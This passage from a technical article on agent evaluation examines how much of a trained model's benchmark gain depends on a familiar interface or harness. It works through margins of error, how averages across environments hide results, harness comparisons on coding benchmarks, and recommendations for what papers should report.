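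SWE-Lego solved 15 points fewer in mini-swe-agent than in OpenHands, yet its lead over the base model was larger there. In OpenCode the gain reversed, because the harness could not parse most of the trained model's tool calls. That is a real failure for anyone who uses OpenCode, but it says almost nothing about the model's ability to fix bugs. (The trained model's OpenHands score comes from its developers, so the gain in that column may mix two test set-ups.)

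Subtracting the base model's drop assumes that a rewrite would lower both models' scores by the same number of points if training had created no dependence. This is doubtful when the base model starts near zero, because its score can't fall much. Comparing the share of its score that each model keeps is a useful check. In SciWorld, the untrained Qwen3-8B kept 88% of its score after the rewrites and the trained one kept 73%. If the trained model had also kept 88%, it would have scored 76 instead of 63. This lowers the estimated loss from 15.8 points to 12.8, which doesn't change the conclusion.

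### Allowing for chance

A test samples a limited number of tasks, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. For a success rate p on n tasks, the standard error, which measures the typical size of this variation, is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). About 95% of the time, the sample's score lies within 1.96 standard errors of the score on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. With a success rate of 50%, where the error is largest, the figures in percentage points are:

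| Quantity | Standard error, 20 tasks | 95% margin | Standard error, 200 tasks | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score | 11.2 | ±21.9 | 3.5 | ±6.9 |
| A gain (two scores) | 15.8 | ±31.0 | 5.0 | ±9.8 |
| The interface-dependent part (two gains) | 22.4 | ±43.8 | 7.1 | ±13.9 |

The margin of error grows with each subtraction because the errors in the scores add up. A test large enough to rank two models can therefore still be too small to show how much of a gain depends on the interface.

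The three worked cases each have 200 tasks. Applying the formula to their actual scores gives these margins:

| Model and environment | Matched gain | Rewritten-interface gain | Interface-dependent part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, WebShop | 75.7 ± 6.4 | 68.6 ± 7.1 | 7.0 ± 9.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, SciWorld | 26.1 ± 8.3 | 10.3 ± 9.6 | 15.8 ± 12.7 |
| Gemma3-12B, ALFWorld | 23.5 ± 9.0 | −3.8 ± 8.4 | 27.3 ± 12.3 |

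(The margins count the two rewrites as one test, since both use the same tasks. WebShop and SciWorld award partial credit, for which the formula gives an upper limit.)

The seven points lost in WebShop could be noise. The losses in SciWorld and ALFWorld are too large for that, although the gain that remains in SciWorld is only slightly larger than its margin of error. The gain in ALFWorld disappeared, but the scores aren't enough to conclude that the trained model is worse than its base model.

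Results from 20 tasks need much more caution. In Movie, Gemma3-4B had a matched gain of 20 points, which amounts to four tasks, and a rewritten-interface gain of −30. The 50-point difference is the largest interface-dependent part among the study's 40 combinations of model and environment. It exceeds its margin of error of about 42 points, but the most extreme of 40 results is likely to be an overestimate, and this one comes from one of the smallest tests, which produce extreme results most often.

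These margins treat the scores as if they came from separate sets of tasks, but both models attempted the same ones, so comparing them task by task is usually more precise. In ALFWorld, the untrained Gemma3-12B solved 45 tasks and the trained one solved 92, but the published averages don't show how many tasks both solved. If the trained model solved everything the untrained model did and 47 more tasks, the standard error of the gain is 3.0 points. If it solved 70 new tasks and failed 23 that the untrained model had solved, the standard error is 4.5 points.

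Related tasks can make a test less informative than its size suggests. For this reason, *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) bases its margins of error on 47 task templates rather than the 201 tasks generated from them. The correction is sometimes small, as in *OpenGameEval* (2026), where 84 programming tasks share 11 game worlds and allowing for this raised the standard errors by 6% on average. The same check would be worthwhile for WebShop, whose requests share much of their wording.

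None of this accounts for variation between training runs, which was very large in the schema-bias experiment. A narrow margin of error for one trained model is weak evidence of how well the training method would work a second time.

### What an average over environments can hide

Papers often condense their results into one average. Here are Gemma3-12B's gains in all ten environments:

| Environment | Test tasks | Matched gain | Rewritten-interface gain |
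|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 200 | +70.5 | +64.2 |
| SciWorld | 200 | +46.0 | +21.1 |
| ALFWorld | 200 | +23.5 | −3.8 |
| TextCraft | 100 | +8.0 | +4.5 |
| BabyAI | 90 | +4.6 | −7.3 |
| BIRD | 200 | −2.0 | +1.8 |
| Maze | 25 | −8.0 | 0.0 |
| Weather | 20 | −30.0 | −45.0 |
| Wordle | 25 | −36.0 | −30.0 |
| Movie | 20 | −70.0 | −75.0 |
| Average, environments weighted equally | | +0.7 | −7.0 |
| Average, tasks weighted equally | | +23.8 | +12.3 |

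Training appears to have had no effect when each environment has equal weight, because a 70-point gain in WebShop cancels a 70-point loss in Movie. When each task has equal weight instead, the same model gained almost 24 points, and about half of that gain survived the rewrites. Both averages are correct, but a reader couldn't learn from either that the whole ALFWorld gain vanished or that the agent had become nearly useless at answering questions about films.

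### When the matched gain is the right number

A company that runs one web shop might object that renamed commands are irrelevant to it. Its argument would go like this:

1. Knowing an interface is a real skill, since an agent that writes the wrong command buys nothing.
2. The company's agent will always work through the interface it trained on.
3. The test requests resemble those of real customers.
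4. Without training, the company would use the base model through that same interface.
5. The matched gain therefore measures what the company gets from training.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold, and the first plainly does. The second is the weakest, because software changes. *Claw-Eval* (2026) avoids testing models in commercial harnesses partly because they change between releases, which makes old scores impossible to reproduce. A company that controls both the model and the shop can keep the commands fixed or retrain after a change. Otherwise, an update could sharply reduce the model's performance. AgentLM-13B lost more than 90% of its WebShop score when two commands were renamed.

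The third premise concerns the choice of tasks, and a company can check it against its own records. The fourth fails if the company can redesign the interface. In BabyAI, replacing the action names with symbols raised the untrained Qwen3-8B's score from 46.8 to 71.1. The trained model scored 84.2 with the same symbols. A company that could use these symbols would therefore gain 13 points from training, rather than the 33 measured with the original interface.

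If all four premises hold, the matched gain supports the claim that this agent handles this shop's requests better than its base model. It also supports buying or deploying the agent for that job. It doesn't support the claim that the agent is better at shopping on other sites, that it would cope with a redesign, or that the training method produces better agents in general. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) answer a similar objection in much the same way in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They accept that a deployed agent combines a model and a harness, and that improvements to either are real, but argue that a score used to rank models has to separate the two.

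### One model in several harnesses

Current coding agents raise this problem on a larger scale. Harnesses such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the minimal mini-swe-agent each have their own tools, prompts and stopping rules. People disagree about how much the choice of harness matters.

The largest controlled comparison found little effect on accuracy. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three open-weight models on 642 software tasks:

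| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

The harness accounted for 0.3% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. But GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved nearly every task, so their scores had almost no room to differ between harnesses. The score of Inkling, the weakest of the three models, varied by 7.5 points between harnesses.

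Zhang and colleagues found the reverse on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Changing the harness moved each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5. Their design favours this result, because they chose three models with similar leaderboard scores and three harnesses that ranged from a bare loop to one with error recovery, checks and rollback. They also count six reversals in the models' order, but three of these involve a lead of half a point, which is one attempt in 200.

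Token use can vary much more between harnesses than accuracy does. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates differed by at most eight points, and most of the differences could be chance, but tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of about 40. They also cite the paper on Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% in one harness and 57.8% in another, with a 65-fold difference in input tokens.

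Public leaderboards suggest far larger effects, but the evidence is weaker. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears with nine harnesses and solves between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks. That range is 29.8 percentage points, while the best and thirtieth entries on the leaderboard are 8.8 points apart. Different teams built these entries with different amounts of effort, so the range can't be attributed to harness design alone. Three entries with the same named harness and the same model solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks, probably because the harness changed between submissions.

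Chance also affects reported gains. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), switching harnesses changed one model's average reward by up to 0.267 on 15 customer-service tasks. Rerunning another model with identical settings changed its average from 0.733 to 0.867, about half as much.

Two harnesses may not be interchangeable even if a model scores the same in both. In *GameASG-Bench* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 18 of 47 game-building tasks in Claude Code and 18 in Codex. It completed eight tasks only in Claude Code and eight others only in Codex. Some of that difference may be ordinary variation between attempts, which a second run in each harness would reveal.

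The best harness also varies by benchmark. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that, on a set of software bugs, an earlier version of the same model scored 36.1% in Codex and 31.1% in a harness called DeepAgents. On another of the paper's benchmarks, DeepAgents led by 45.8% to 37.6%.

### Training with a developer's own tools

These comparisons measure the effect of changing harnesses, but not how much of that effect comes from training. A harness can help any model, even one that has never used it, by supplying better tools or error messages.

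OpenAI confirms that it trains models with particular tools. *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, a guide to one of the company's earlier coding models, strongly recommends OpenAI's own `apply_patch` tool because the model "has been trained to excel at this diff format", which is the tool's way of writing changes to a file. The guide explains that the model trained mainly with a terminal tool, and that other tools work best when their names, arguments and output stay close to those of the terminal commands they replace. Custom tools for other purposes can work but need more experimentation. OpenAI also says that the model can reliably use dedicated file-reading tools instead of the terminal, so the guide describes a preference for familiar tools rather than a complete dependence on them. It gives no scores, so a reader can't work out how many points the model would lose with a less familiar tool.

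Training is only a conjectured explanation for why a company's model does well in the company's own harness. Zhang and colleagues cite results on SWE-bench Pro in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Familiarity with Claude Code's tools could account for some of the 9.5-point difference, but so could better tools or better handling of long histories. Renaming the tools inside Claude Code would help separate these explanations. But outsiders could measure only the drop in the trained model's score, because they can't test the same model as it was before agent training.

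Open models allow a more direct test. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) compares models fine-tuned for the SWE-agent harness with the raw model. The fine-tuned models did better inside that harness, but one of them, SWE-agent-LM-32B, did not beat the raw model when neither had a harness. This is evidence that a gain in one harness need not carry over to ordinary coding, although removing the harness changes the task much more than renaming a tool does.

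Large models can also call tools that an interface doesn't define. *Orchard* reports that Qwen3.5-397B occasionally did this in OpenHands during the collection of training data. Habits from earlier training are a plausible cause, but the paper did not test for one.

### What a paper should report

A reader can judge a reported gain if the paper provides the following:

1. **All four scores, for each environment and each rewrite.** Zhang and colleagues recommend at least a two-by-two grid of models and harnesses, with the same tasks, scoring script and stopping rules throughout. For a paper about training, the two models are the base and the trained version, and the second interface can be as simple as a set of new action names.
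2. **The complete interface.** This includes the prompt, tool schema, worked examples, turn limit and treatment of invalid calls. Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" that also covers memory, retries, checks and permissions. Dan and colleagues name the model, its reasoning setting and its harness beside every score, because all three affect it.
3. **What the model had already practised.** The paper should list every environment and tool format used at any stage of training, including supervised warm-ups. Where the developers of a base model don't disclose its training data, the paper should say so.
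4. **Margins of error and results for every task.** *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for standard errors, including for related questions and for two models tested on the same questions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends paired tests such as McNemar's, which looks only at tasks that one model solved and the other failed. When Liu and colleagues applied it to the top 30 entries on SWE-bench Verified, it could not separate any of the 29 neighbouring pairs.
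5. **The smallest effect the test could detect.** With separate samples and success rates near 50%, a study needs about 200 tasks per score for an 80% chance of detecting an interface-dependent part of 20 points. For ten points it needs about 780, and for five points about 3,100. Pairing and repeated attempts reduce these numbers. *OpenGameEval*, which compares models task by task, can detect a gap of 9.2 points between a typical pair of models with only 84 tasks.
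6. **Several training runs, if the claim is about a method.** The base model needs testing only once on each interface, but every trained copy needs its own pair of scores.

Most of this takes little effort compared with training. Testing under new names requires a small translation program and one more evaluation of each model. In benchmarks that follow the CUBE standard from Lacoste and colleagues, the `tool_config` setting can supply the renamed tools.
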